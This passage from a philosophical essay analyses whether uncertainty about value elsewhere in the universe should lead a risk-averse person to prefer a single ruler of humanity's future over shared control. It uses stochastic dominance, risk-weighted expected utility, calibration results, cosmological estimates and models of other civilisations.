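Under shared control, the gap comes entirely from the background. Under the ruler, there is an even chance that the two draws also differ by 100 in the foreground. For a Laplace background, the expected gap when the foregrounds differ by y is:

h(y) = y + (λ/2)(3 + y/λ) exp(−y/λ)

The ruler leads by 10 in expected value, so his lead in REU is:

10 − ¼ [h(100) − h(0)]

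Any gamble that is small compared with λ adds approximately its mean minus its variance divided by 4λ. The ruler's variance is 2,500, so his lead is about 10 − 625/λ.

| Background scale λ | Ruler's lead in REU | Approximate lead | Chance of success he needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No background | −15.0 | – | 63.2% |
| 25 | −6.0 | −15.0 | 55.8% |
| 53 | 0.0 | −1.8 | 50.0% |
| 100 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 45.9% |
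| 122 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 44.9% |
| 200 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 43.0% |
| 500 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 41.2% |
| 1,000 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 40.6% |

The person who needed a 63 per cent chance of a near-best future before handing over power will accept a 50 per cent chance once λ exceeds about 53. The background's standard deviation is then about 75, less than the value of one near-best future. When λ is between 53 and 122, dominance allows either choice, but her own rule requires her to choose the ruler. At 122, her caution still removes about half of the ruler's lead but no longer changes her choice.

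A more cautious person needs a wider background before she switches. With r(p) = p³, REU is the expected value of the lowest of three draws, and she switches at a λ of about 87. Higher exponents move the switching point towards 122 but never past it, because at 122 the ruler dominates. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, consider even p² rather extreme. Someone with p² who values every dollar equally turns down an even chance of winning $299 or losing $100, and with p³ she turns it down even if the prize is $699.

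The shape of the tails matters much less here than it did for dominance. No normal background makes the ruler dominate, but a normal background with a standard deviation of about 64 is enough for the person with r(p) = p² to choose him. Her choice doesn't depend on totals ten standard deviations below the mean, because she doesn't give them overwhelming weight. This makes the reply from value elsewhere more robust against her than the dominance theorems suggest. An independent background of any shape also can't make her more averse to the ruler than she is with no background, because the foreground can widen the expected gap between two draws by at most its own expected gap of 50. The ruler therefore never trails by more than 15.

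### Concave and bounded utility

A person who maximises the expected utility of total value also averages over the background. If her utility function is u, she evaluates a foreground outcome x by:

v(x) = E[u(W + x)]

The slope of v at x is the average slope of u over all the totals she might reach. A bend in u therefore affects her choice less if the background makes her unsure which side of the bend she will be on.

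Suppose she counts each unit of value below a total of 40 three times as heavily as each unit above it. With no background, the possible gain from choosing the ruler counts for 60 and the possible loss counts for 120, so she refuses him. With a Laplace background centred at 0, she accepts him once λ exceeds about 46, because the background may put the total well above 40 even if the foreground turns out badly, or below 40 even if it turns out well.

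Bounded utility gives a similar result. Suppose her utility is 1 − exp(−v/50) when the total v is positive and exp(v/50) − 1 when it is negative, so that it always lies between −1 and 1. Without a background, shared control has an expected utility of 0.55 and the ruler 0.43. With a Laplace background centred at 0, she switches to the ruler at a λ of about 56.

The centre of the background also matters for this person, unlike for the follower of REU. If the background is centred far above zero, almost all her remaining concern is with its lower tail, and her switching point moves up towards 122. If it is centred far below zero, her utility curves the other way and she may welcome the gamble even with a narrow background.

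Bounding value also faces a moral objection. Baker endorses Bradley Monton's point that an additional orphan's well-being matters just as much as that of the orphans already counted. If goodness itself had an upper limit, people here could matter less merely because others elsewhere were flourishing. The objection is weaker if the bound describes only an attitude to risk, but someone with that attitude will still be nearly indifferent to what happens here whenever she expects total value to be enormous.

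A narrow background can instead make someone more cautious. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of total value. If the background is known to be worth 30, she slightly prefers the ruler, whose expected utility is 8.44, to shared control, at 8.37. If the background is equally likely to be worth 0 or 60, shared control has an expected utility of 8.16 and the ruler only 7.60. The average background is still 30, but the total could now be zero, and her utility falls very steeply near zero. Economists call utility functions that respond to background risk in this way "risk vulnerable". Uncertainty about value elsewhere therefore doesn't always weaken the case for shared control.

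Wide backgrounds don't persuade everyone either. With exponential utility, the background has no effect on her choice as long as her expected utility is finite. Restricting attention to risk-averse people does not lower the dominance threshold for that reason. Mu and colleagues prove a second theorem about second-order dominance, under which every risk-averse maximiser of expected utility prefers the dominant option. Their measure of the background becomes:

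1 / (greatest value of g/G)

Here G is the probability that the background is at or below a given level. For some backgrounds, this makes the requirement easier to meet. For a Laplace background, the requirement is still λ, so the threshold remains 122, and the people who still disagree below it are those with exponential utility.

But these people are unusual. Someone with the exponential utility function −exp(−v/100) would refuse a gamble with an even chance of losing 70, no matter how much she could gain otherwise, even a billion near-best futures.

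### What economists found about background risk

In decisions about money, too, a particular risk-averse rule can favor a gamble with less background uncertainty than dominance needs. Mu and colleagues test cumulative prospect theory, a model in which losses weigh more than gains and people distort probabilities, using the parameters that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992. For a person who fits this model to accept an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, a Laplace background with a standard deviation of $62 is enough, compared with $156 for dominance. If the background is normal, a standard deviation of $44 is enough for the person to accept.

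Economists had already questioned caution about small gambles in another way. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that an expected-utility maximiser who refuses a modestly favourable bet at every level of wealth must also refuse some extremely favourable ones. If someone turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 whenever her wealth is below $300,000, then with $290,000 she must also turn down an even chance of winning $12 million or losing $2,000.

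Rabin's reasoning applies equally to the ruler. Suppose that a person with concave utility refuses him at every possible level of background value. For her, a gain of 60 is then always worth less than a loss of 40, so the utility of an extra unit must fall by more than a third each time the total rises by 100. All the gains she could ever make are therefore worth at most:

100 × (1 + ⅔ + (⅔)² + …) = 300

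in units of what one more unit is worth to her now. She must refuse an even chance of losing 300, the value of three near-best futures, even if the alternative is to gain a million of them. Few people who favour shared control would want to accept this. They can avoid it by admitting that they would choose the ruler at some levels of background value, but then they need to know which levels are likely.

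*Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) extends this criticism to rules other than expected utility. A 2006 draft with the same title identifies an exception. Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin introduced in 1982, can combine strong aversion to small gambles with sensible attitudes to large ones when utility is linear. Buchak's rule, REU, has the same mathematical form, so someone who follows it can consistently refuse the ruler at every known level of background value. Safra and Segal note that a challenge to such a person requires background risk.

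According to Mu and colleagues, the 2008 article shows that someone with a suitably smooth risk-averse rule who rejects a small favourable gamble whatever the background risk must also reject very attractive large ones. They also report that Barberis, Huang and Thaler reached a similar conclusion about people who are averse to disappointment and evaluate risks in stages over time. Both results concern what people must do in other choices if they stay cautious. The table above is more direct because it shows the follower of REU abandoning shared control in the choice at issue.

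Rules that evaluate risks in separate stages can remain risk-averse despite background risk. Freeman (2017), in *Risk taking with background risk under recursive rank-dependent utility*, studies people who treat the background and the gamble as a compound lottery, meaning a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries. They value one stage and use the result to value the next, rather than combining all the probabilities. Freeman finds that background risk makes such people more risk-averse if their utility is risk vulnerable.

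Given any background value w, a person with r(p) = p² and linear utility first values the ruler at w + 25 and shared control at w + 40. She then accounts for her uncertainty about w, which leaves shared control ahead by 15, however large λ is. *Calibration without reduction for non-expected utility* (Freeman 2015) shows more generally that rules of this kind can allow for caution about both small and large stakes, even with background risk.

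The drawback is that she cares how the uncertainty is divided into stages, not only how likely each final total is. When λ exceeds 122, she prefers shared control even though, for every level of total value, the ruler gives at least as high a chance of reaching it. Anyone who defends their caution this way must therefore give up the principle that makes dominance so hard to reject.

### Whether REU must take in the whole world

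These calculations assume that a follower of REU should include value elsewhere. An expected utility maximiser can often leave it out by giving each option's immediate result an average utility, but a follower of REU can't simplify her choice so freely. Thoma and Weisberg illustrate this with a gamble that has equal chances of 0, 1 and 2. For r(p) = p², its REU is 5/9. The two lower outcomes, treated as an even chance of 0 or 1, have an REU of ¼. But if we replace both of them with a single outcome worth ¼, the REU of the whole gamble falls to 4/9, because grouping the outcomes changes the spread of risk, which REU takes into account.

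Buchak therefore applies the rule to final outcomes, described in enough detail to include everything the person cares about. Thoma and Weisberg argue that this undermines the best-known argument for the rule, which is based on the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Expected utility theory rules out having both preferences. If $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, REU with r(p) = p² allows both, though the certain million has a value of 1, only slightly more than the first gamble's 0.9901.

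But someone who receives a million dollars still faces uncertainty about the rest of her life. Thoma and Weisberg represent this by replacing each prize with a normal distribution around its utility. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the sure million scores 0.887 and the gamble 0.900, and the follower of REU now makes the same choices as an expected utility maximiser. With a standard deviation of 0.1, a slightly more risk-averse r restores the usual preferences, but a standard deviation that small requires her to be almost perfectly certain that life with the million would be better than the life she now expects without it.

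In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) agrees that the rule applies to whole worlds but defends it in two ways. First, she changes the model of the background. A million dollars makes the worst lives much less likely, so she skews its distribution towards high utilities, with a long tail of bad ones, and skews the distribution for no prize in the opposite direction. She also makes $5 million only 1.3 times as good as $1 million. She then recovers the usual preferences with r(p) = p² and a spread that she gives as 0.17. But that figure is the scale parameter of a skewed normal distribution, and the standard deviation is only about 0.106, so her model works only if the uncertainty is nearly as small as in the model she wanted to improve on.

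This defence wouldn't transfer easily to the choice of ruler anyway, because it depends on the prize changing the distribution of everything else in a person's life, and background value is by definition the same under either option.

Buchak's other defence is that thought experiments ask people to ignore complications. Someone considering the Allais choices should treat the million as a fixed good, and REU correctly captures the reasoning that makes certainty attractive. Buchak accepts that this reasoning is misapplied if people really face the more complicated choices. That seems a reasonable defence of REU as a theory, but it doesn't help someone who uses REU to support shared control. The choice between a certain 40 and a coin toss for 100 is also a thought experiment, and in the real choice she must, by Buchak's own standard, include whatever else in the universe she cares about.

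Thoma and Weisberg add that Buchak had already accepted that, under plausible assumptions, followers of the two theories make much the same choices about whole worlds. Whether this holds for the ruler depends on the size of λ. A lottery prize is small compared with the uncertainties of a life, but humanity's long-term future might not be small compared with those of the universe.

### Whether a long series of choices can replace the background

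Zhao's argument for expected value relies on a long series of choices instead of a background. One of his cases uses the running example's numbers multiplied by ten. A disease has infected 1,000 people, and an official can either save 400 for certain or take an even chance of saving everyone or no one. Many people would save the 400. But if officials faced 100 such choices with independent results, always taking the gamble would have about a 97.2 per cent chance of saving more people in total than always saving the 400.

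The choices needn't be identical. Zhao compares two long series of independent options in which each member of the first has a higher expected value than its counterpart in the second. The first series' expected total advantage grows in proportion to the length of the series, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length because independent risks partly cancel. Once the series are long enough, all but extraordinarily risk-averse people will prefer the first. The exceptions are people whose utility functions fall exponentially or faster as outcomes get worse. Wide background uncertainty can also fail to cancel this kind of risk aversion.

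A preference about a series of choices doesn't by itself settle a single decision. Zhao connects the two through resolute choice, the principle that a person should adopt the best long-term plan and stick to it even when she would prefer to deviate. Otherwise she might choose the safe option every time and end up with a series she considers worse. Thoma (2019) makes a related argument against REU in *Risk aversion and the long run*, that people who follow REU and are guided by their attitudes to extended courses of action will make roughly the same choices that expected utility theory recommends.

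Zhao concedes that his argument can fail if one decision, as the choice of who controls the long-term future may be, has much larger stakes than all the others combined. Suppose that a person with r(p) = p² also faces 10,000 independent choices, each a thousandth the size of this one: a certain 0.04, or an even chance of 0.1 or 0. We can score three plans by REU:

| Plan | REU |
|---|---|
| Always take the safe option | 440 |
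| Always maximise expected value | about 524 |
| Maximise expected value except when choosing who controls the future | about 537 |

She prefers always maximising expected value to always playing safe, as Zhao predicts. But the best plan makes an exception for the ruler, and if she chose resolutely she would then be committed to shared control. Her other choices add background uncertainty with a standard deviation of only 5, and she would need about 64 to favour the ruler instead. Reaching that would take about 1.6 million such choices.

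Zhao also offers a version that covers everyone's decisions, in which a person should follow the rule she would most like everybody to follow, since she has no good reason to exempt herself. This argument could apply even to a choice that each civilisation makes only once. If eight civilisations faced the running example with independent results, the person with r(p) = p² would prefer that they all chose rulers, by about 321 to 320. With seven, she would prefer that they all chose shared control.

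Nobody knows whether there are seven others. If they exist, their uncertain futures are already part of the background and count towards λ whether or not she accepts a rule for everyone. Zhao's argument adds something only if she should choose as though she were deciding for them too. Someone who rejects that idea can reasonably treat control of humanity's future as a single choice. Whether she should still choose the ruler depends on how uncertain the background is.

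## Estimating how uncertain value elsewhere is

In the running example a near-best future is worth 100, so the threshold of 122 for λ is about 1.2 near-best futures. A background with λ at this threshold has an interquartile range (the distance between its 25th and 75th percentiles) of about 1.7 near-best futures. Tarsney uses the interquartile range to estimate how widely background value is spread, and concludes that this range must be at least around 10⁹ life equivalents, where one life equivalent is the value of saving a typical happy human life.

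A spread of 10⁹ is ample for choices about a few lives, but whoever controls the long-term future may determine the value of everything our descendants can reach. Tarsney cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a civilisation from Earth might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. If a near-best future is worth that much, the reply needs a spread about 10⁴³ times larger. Tarsney offers 10⁹ only as a minimum and thinks the true figure may be very much larger.

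### What the choice cannot affect

The past is the clearest case of background value. Tarsney cites an estimate that about 10¹¹ humans have lived, and he infers from present animal populations that there have been more than 10¹⁸ mammals and 10²¹ vertebrates. Nobody knows whether their lives were good on balance. This uncertainty might be large compared with the value of the future if humanity never left Earth, but it is negligible compared with a future of 10⁵² lives, even if each animal counts as much as a person.

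Animals on other planets barely change this estimate, at least within the visible universe. *A Map of the Universe* puts the number of stars there at about 6 × 10²². If every star had a planet with as many vertebrates as Earth has had, the total would be 6 × 10⁴³, still less than a hundred-millionth of 10⁵². To be uncertain enough, the background probably has to include other civilisations that spread through space, or a universe far larger than its visible part.

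In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how much of the universe anything leaving Earth now could ever affect. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, even light leaving now can only reach galaxies that are currently within 16.5 billion light years. Ord calls this region the affectable universe, and it holds about 20 billion galaxies. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, so for every galaxy our descendants could affect, it contains about 21 that they could not.

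| Region | Volume, if the affectable universe is 1 |
|---|---|
| Reachable at a tenth of the speed of light | 0.001 |
| Affectable universe | 1 |
| Observable universe | 22 |
| Everything that will ever be visible from Earth | 55 |
| Whole universe, if finite | at least 170 |

The last row combines Ord's distances with a result that Tarsney cites. Vardanyan and colleagues used measurements of the curvature of space to find, with 99 per cent confidence, that the universe is at least 7.7 times as large as its observable part. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* likewise concludes that the universe is much bigger than what we can observe, unless it is so small that we already see all of it.

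Astronomers broadly agree on the edge of the affectable region. They measure its distance by redshift, which is how much expansion has stretched a galaxy's light. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) puts the edge at a redshift of about 1.8, as Ord does, and *A Map of the Universe* earlier put it at 1.69. All these figures assume that expansion keeps accelerating. If it doesn't, our descendants could reach further and affect some of what now looks like background.

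Travel speed matters more than any remaining disagreement about the edge. At a tenth of the speed of light, spacecraft could reach a thousandth of the affectable volume, or about 20 million galaxies. The observable universe would then have room for about 22,000 regions of that size instead of 22. Slower travel makes a near-best future smaller compared with everything else, which strengthens the reply.

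Even inside the affectable universe, some events are beyond our influence. Ord calculates that something leaving now at the speed of light would take 30 billion years to reach half of the galaxies it could ever reach. Whatever happens in a distant galaxy before the first signal from Earth arrives is part of the background.

### Galaxies that others would take

If other civilisations would settle galaxies that our descendants left empty, what happens in those galaxies depends on what our descendants do, so not everything those civilisations do counts as background.

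This could involve a lot of value. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) models "grabby" civilisations, which expand quickly and keep the space they take. In this model, when a new one appears, others already control on average between a third and a half of the universe. If our descendants became grabby, they would probably have to share the region that Ord describes, and neighbouring civilisations would take whatever our descendants left.

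Suppose a ruler who turns out badly leaves our galaxies empty, and neighbours move in and create a future there worth 20. The ruler's bad outcome is then worth 20 instead of 0, so he does either 60 better or 20 worse than shared control, and his riskiness index falls from 122 to about 33. But if the neighbours create something worth −20, his expected value falls to 40, which only equals that of shared control, and no background can make him dominate shared control. What the neighbours would do with our galaxies is therefore part of the gamble, and only what they do in places we would never contest belongs to the background.

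### Tarsney's case for a wide background

Tarsney gives separate arguments that the probability distribution of background value has large tails and that it is widely spread. A distribution has large tails, in his sense, if its density changes by at most some fixed proportion from one unit of value to the next. Without such a limit, a person would have to find one extreme hypothesis enormously more probable than an almost identical one, such as that the universe contains minus 19 trillion units of value rather than minus 19 trillion and one. Nobody has evidence that could justify such fine distinctions.

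This argument is persuasive, but it shows only that a limit exists. The ruler is guaranteed to dominate only if the density falls by no more than a factor of about 2.3 each time the background gets worse by one near-best future. That step is much bigger than one life, and it is not absurd to think it could make a hypothesis ten times less probable.

His more concrete argument starts from the size of the universe. Vardanyan and colleagues propose what they call the astronomer's prior, which treats every value of the curvature parameter Ω between 0 and 1 as equally likely if the universe is finite. The less curved a finite universe is, the larger its volume V:

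V ∝ Ω^(−3/2), so P(V > v) ∝ v^(−2/3)

When v rises a thousandfold, the chance of exceeding v falls only a hundredfold, far more slowly than in a Laplace distribution. Observations rule out the smallest universes but can't measure curvature more finely than about one part in 10,000, so they hardly affect this tail. If we exclude universes smaller than 170 affectable volumes, half of the remaining probability lies above about 480 volumes, and one per cent lies above 170,000.

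Tarsney makes two further assumptions to get from the size of the universe to the value in it. The first is that larger universes don't have correspondingly fewer inhabitants in each region, which he can't think of a reason to doubt. The second is that average welfare has some chance of being positive and some chance of being negative, which he considers unassailable. He also points out that a little credence in one heavy-tailed model is enough to give the whole mixture of models large tails.

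Tarsney lists three sources of background uncertainty: the past, the rest of the universe, and people's future choices. Future choices are a good source when a decision affects only a few lives, because many similar decisions will follow. But whoever controls the long-term future will make or shape most later decisions on Earth, so the results of those decisions mostly belong to the foreground. The past is too small to add much, so nearly all the background uncertainty has to come from the rest of the universe.

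Tarsney extends his argument to people who care only about their village, their nation or life that began on Earth. They too are usually uncertain about far more than one ordinary choice can affect. But someone who cares only about life from Earth has almost no background uncertainty when she chooses who will control its future, so the reply has little force for her.

### How many others there may be

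Estimates of the number of other civilisations usually start from the Drake equation. It multiplies the rate at which stars form by the share with planets, the number of habitable planets per such star, the shares of these that develop life, intelligence and detectable technology, and the average time for which a civilisation remains detectable. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, show why using a single best guess for each factor is misleading.

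"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example in which the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the average of 0.1 for every factor, that chance is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have about 100 civilisations and almost no chance of being empty. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time, because a few low values can make the product tiny.

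The real factors are much more uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues represent the rate at which life begins by a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The expected number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy then has a mean of 27 million but a median of 0.32. Before taking into account that we see no aliens, they find a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The chance is 10 per cent when they sample from other researchers' published values, which are less uncertain.

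The 38 per cent rises to between 39 and 85 per cent once we account for the fact that nobody has detected aliens. Failed searches for signals from nearby stars barely change the estimate, because they cover so little of the galaxy. The 85 per cent figure comes from the observation that nobody seems to have settled our part of the galaxy, which is strong evidence if civilisations tend to spread and we would notice if they had.

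We might not notice settlement elsewhere. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that infrared surveys are evidence against galaxies full of machines that absorb most of the starlight and give off waste heat, but do not rule out expansion by machines that are harder to detect. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) also finds that rapidly expanding civilisations could be present but unobservable, or absent. If someone starts with an even chance that our searches would miss settlement completely, Bayes' rule lowers the 85 per cent to about 53.

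The grabby model suggests a more crowded universe. It is appealing because it explains why humans appeared so early in the universe's history. Expanding civilisations will soon fill all the available space, so any species that arises independently has to do so before then. The model assumes that these civilisations expand very fast, which explains why we don't see them, since their light would reach us only shortly before they did. If they control a third to a half of the unreachable part of the observable universe, they already hold between 7 and 11 volumes the size of our affectable universe. This estimate depends on the claim that humans' early appearance needs explaining.

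### A model with N civilisations

Let N be the number of civilisations out of our reach, and let m be the average value that such civilisations tend to produce. Each one also differs from m by an independent amount e with standard deviation s. The background is then:

W = Nm + e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N

If N is known, the independent differences partly cancel, so their combined standard deviation is s√N. A change in m affects every civilisation, so uncertainty about m doesn't cancel, and its contribution to the standard deviation grows in proportion to N.

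Suppose that s is 50, as for the ruler in the running example, and that m is equally likely to be 20 or −20.

| Number of civilisations | Spread from independent differences | Spread from the sign of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 |
| 10 | 158 | 200 |
| 100 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,581 | 20,000 |

Beyond about six civilisations, the sign of the average contributes more than all the independent differences together.

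Uncertainty about N can matter just as much. Suppose N is equally likely to be 100 or 10,000. Independent differences then contribute a standard deviation of about 3,600. If m is known to be 20, uncertainty about N contributes 99,000, and if the sign of m is also unknown, this rises to about 141,000. Background uncertainty therefore comes mostly from a few broad questions, such as whether advanced civilisations tend to contain more happiness than suffering. The answers might also be evidence about how a ruler here would turn out, in which case the background would not be independent of the value of the future here.

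The dominance test applies directly to one version of the model. If N follows an exponential distribution, treated as continuous, and m is equally likely to be 20 or −20, then Nm has exactly a Laplace distribution. Its scale λ is 20 times the mean of N, so the ruler dominates once the expected number of civilisations is about six. The independent differences change the true curve slightly, but the example shows that a few civilisations would be enough if each mattered about as much as ours.

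Most civilisations may matter much less than that. In Forethought's model of powerholders, a randomly chosen single ruler produces an expected value of 0.01, because almost nobody aims at the best future. If the average civilisation elsewhere had a value of 0.01 or −0.01, it would take about 12,200 of them to raise λ to the threshold.

The observable universe has room for only about 21 other civilisations with regions as large as our affectable universe. If there are thousands in that space, they have smaller regions, and ours will probably be smaller too. Someone who expects thousands of civilisations that each control as much as we might has to believe either that travel is slow or that the universe extends far beyond what we can see.

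### Probably alone, or one of thousands

A person might expect about 5,000 such civilisations and have no idea whether they are good on average. In the exponential model with averages of 20 or −20, her λ is 100,000, more than 800 times the threshold. If she follows REU with r(p) = p², the ruler's lead is almost the full 10, and even a large error in her estimate of N would not change her choice.

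Now take someone who thinks we are probably alone. Let a be the chance that the rest of the universe holds almost no uncertain value, and suppose that otherwise the background is very wide. Her REU is the expected value of the lower of two independent draws. Both draws come from the empty universe with probability a², and in that case the risk of the ruler costs her the full 25 that it costs with no background. In all other cases it costs her almost nothing. So:

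Ruler's lead in REU ≈ 10 − 25a²

| Chance that we are effectively alone | Ruler's lead in REU |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0 |
| 39% | 6.2 |
| 63% | 0.0 |
| 85% | −8.1 |
| 100% | −15.0 |

Sandberg and colleagues give a range of 39 to 85 per cent, so the switching point lies near its middle. Two people with the same attitude to risk and the same astronomical data could make opposite choices if they disagree about how easily life begins or how visible settlers would be.

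Their figures are for the observable universe, and a larger universe has more chances to contain someone else. By a rough calculation from their curve, a universe 10 billion times as large would reduce the initial 38 per cent chance that we are alone only to about 31 per cent, because the rate at which life begins is uncertain by so many orders of magnitude. Some theories imply a universe much larger than that. Tarsney mentions one lower bound, extrapolated from a model of the early universe's rapid inflation, of 10 to the power 10 to the power 10 to the power 122 times the volume within which galaxies recede slower than light. Anyone who takes such theories seriously should think it very unlikely that we are alone.

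Dominance is much more sensitive than REU to the chance that we are alone. With probability a, shared control guarantees a total of 40 above the almost known background, while the ruler has only an even chance of reaching it. That gives shared control a lead of a/2 at this level. If the background otherwise has a Laplace distribution with the same centre, the ruler's lead there is only about 5/λ, so he can dominate only if:

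a ≤ 10/λ, approximately

A one per cent chance that we are alone is enough to prevent dominance when λ is 1,000, and about 0.05 per cent is enough when λ is 20,000. Widening the background in the cases where we are not alone makes the condition for dominance harder to meet, because it leaves less probability near the level where shared control has its advantage.

This limits Tarsney's point about mixtures. A mixture also inherits the sharp peak of its narrowest hypothesis. Pomatto and colleagues proved that adding independent noise can't undo dominance, but their result doesn't cover the possibility that we are alone, which is a chance that there is no noise.

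A strong opinion about the sign of m can have a similar effect. If someone using the exponential model is 90 per cent sure that other civilisations are good on average, the density jumps ninefold at zero. For a wide background, the ruler dominates only if the chance of a negative average is at least 40 per cent, unless something else smooths out the jump.

### Why value elsewhere must possibly be terrible

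The requirement on the lower tail of the distribution of background value is the easiest to miss. If that distribution has a single peak, only thresholds below the peak can stop the ruler from dominating. The possibility that other civilisations are very good therefore can't meet this requirement, however good they might be.

Suppose someone believes that the rest of the universe can't be worth less than some floor F, perhaps because she thinks life elsewhere is always at least slightly good, so that an empty universe is the worst case. Shared control then guarantees a total of at least F + 40. The total under the ruler could be lower, since he may add 0 when the background is worth less than F + 40. So the ruler doesn't dominate shared control, even if the background could be worth a billion near-best futures. Limited liability is different because the background there has no floor.

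Most people would accept that some civilisations are terrible, but that isn't enough to cancel risk-averse reasons for sharing control. Suppose each civilisation elsewhere independently produces a value of 100 or −50 with equal chance. The average is 25, so if there are many civilisations, the total is very likely to be hugely positive. It could still be negative, but the chance falls quickly as the total gets worse.

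We can check whether this lower tail is thick enough with the exponential utility function from before, −exp(−v/c). If V is the value of one civilisation, then:

E[exp(−W/c)] = E[φ^N], where φ = E[exp(−V/c)]

The riskiness index of V is about 104. If c is 110, φ is just below 1, so φ^N can't exceed 1 and the person's expected utility is finite whatever she believes about N, even if the expected number of civilisations is infinite. The background then doesn't affect her comparison. Since 110 is less than 122, she refuses the ruler, so the ruler doesn't dominate.

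The result changes if all the civilisations might tend to be bad. Suppose there is some fixed chance that every civilisation produces either 50 or −100 instead, with an average of −25. More civilisations then make the worst totals worse. If N has no upper limit and a thick enough tail, the negative side of the background has no lower limit and a thick tail too. This requires the chance of a negative average to persist as N grows. A few unlucky regions aren't enough if a large universe would almost certainly be good overall.

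Tarsney's conditions fit this picture, since he relies on a universe with no known maximum size and an average welfare that could be positive or negative. Wild animals may suffer more than they flourish, and powerful civilisations could create suffering on a vast scale. Someone who takes these possibilities seriously meets the lower-tail requirement more easily than an optimist does. An optimist who is confident that other civilisations do well can't use dominance to argue for the ruler.

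The lower tail matters much less under REU. Take an optimist who expects 1,000 civilisations in the exponential model and is sure that their average value is 20. If the independent differences are small enough to ignore, her background can't fall below zero, so the ruler doesn't dominate. But the chance that her background is between 0 and 40 is only about 0.2 per cent, and under REU with r(p) = p² the ruler still leads by about 9.9.

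## Checking that the background is independent and that values add up

The dominance theorems make two assumptions that can fail. The first is that the background is independent of both the choice of controller and its outcome. The second is that total value is the sum of value here and value elsewhere.

### Facts that rulers everywhere may share

Whether the background is independent depends on why the ruler has only an even chance of turning out well. If the reason is luck, such as which of several rivals wins power, we can learn nothing about distant civilisations from how he turns out. But the reason may instead be that we don't know something general that also affects rulers elsewhere, such as whether absolute power corrupts almost any mind.

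Moral uncertainty can have the same effect. Suppose the ruler would fill space with digital minds, and nobody knows whether such minds have any welfare. His future is worth 100 if they do and 0 if they don't. Whether digital minds have welfare also determines the value of every civilisation elsewhere that has filled its region with them. Shared control, which would also make room for other kinds of life, might be worth about 40 either way.

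To see how much this matters, let the background be 100 higher if single rulers turn out well and 100 lower if they turn out badly. An independent Laplace background with scale λ comes on top. Without that independent part, the totals are:

| | Shared control | Single ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Single rulers turn out well | 140 | 200 |
| Single rulers turn out badly | −60 | −100 |

The ruler's lead in expected value is still 10. But for a Laplace background, the chance of ending up below a very low threshold is proportional to the average of exp(−x/λ) over the totals x in the table. The ruler can therefore dominate only if:

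exp(−200/λ) + exp(100/λ) ≤ exp(−140/λ) + exp(60/λ)

With u = exp(20/λ), this becomes:

u¹⁵ − u¹³ − u³ + 1 ≤ 0

The left side is zero at u = 1 and u ≈ 1.033, and negative in between. Dominance is therefore impossible if λ is below about 616, compared with 122 for an independent background. Above 616 the ruler dominates, because the higher thresholds are easier for him to pass.

The threshold rises because very low totals are more likely in a universe where rulers turn out badly, and there the ruler loses 40 instead of gaining 60. If the shared fact raises or lowers the background by k, and k is much larger than 100, the ruler dominates only if λ is at least about 4.9k. Dominance therefore depends on how large the independent uncertainty is compared with the correlated part.

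Someone who follows REU with r(p) = p² also needs a wider background. She switches to the ruler at a λ of about 286, compared with 53 under independence.

Negative correlation has the opposite effect. It could arise if human rulers would fill space with biological life, most other civilisations create digital minds, and only one of the two has any value. If the background is 100 lower when the ruler turns out well and 100 higher when he turns out badly, the totals are 0 or 100 under the ruler and −60 or 140 under shared control. The ruler is now the safer choice, and every risk-averse person who maximises expected utility prefers him, even if λ is zero. Full dominance still requires a λ of about 369, but only because shared control has the better chance of reaching extremely high totals, which doesn't help someone who wanted shared control for safety.

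### When the shared facts explain most of the uncertainty

A ruler's success might depend on the same broad questions that account for most of the spread in the background. If so, the correlated part grows with the number of civilisations, and it could exceed 100 if the background includes thousands of them.

In the exponential model of the number of civilisations, their average value is equally likely to be 20 or −20. Suppose the ruler here turns out well with probability q if the others are good on average, and with probability 1 − q if they are bad. His overall chance of turning out well is still one half. At totals far below zero, only the universes with bad civilisations matter, and in those his expected value is 100(1 − q). If the background is very wide, giving him control can dominate a guaranteed 40 only if that expected value is at least 40, so q can't exceed 0.6.

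The follower of REU with r(p) = p² gives universes in the worse half of her distribution an average weight of 1.5 and those in the better half an average weight of 0.5. With a very wide background, the ruler's lead is therefore:

½ × 1.5 × (60 − 100q) + ½ × 0.5 × (100q − 40) = 35 − 50q

| Ruler's chance if others are good / bad | His lead in expected value if others are bad | His lead in REU |
|---|---|---|
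| 50% / 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 60% / 40% | 0 | 5 |
| 70% / 30% | −10 | 0 |
| 80% / 20% | −20 | −5 |
| 100% / 0% | −40 | −15 |

In the last row her loss is 15, the same as with no background. So even an enormous background gives her no reason to change her mind if the ruler succeeds only in cases where everyone else does.

More civilisations can't lower these thresholds, since the table already assumes that λ is arbitrarily large. The reply from value elsewhere therefore depends on a claim about the ruler as well as one about the universe. Learning how other civilisations turned out must change his chance of success by no more than 10 percentage points either way for dominance, or 20 for this follower of REU. Nobody has measured anything like this. Someone who thinks the ruler's character is mostly an accident of history could easily accept the claim, but someone who fears power itself, or doubts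 the moral theory behind a single plan for the future, might not.

### If our choice is evidence about choices elsewhere

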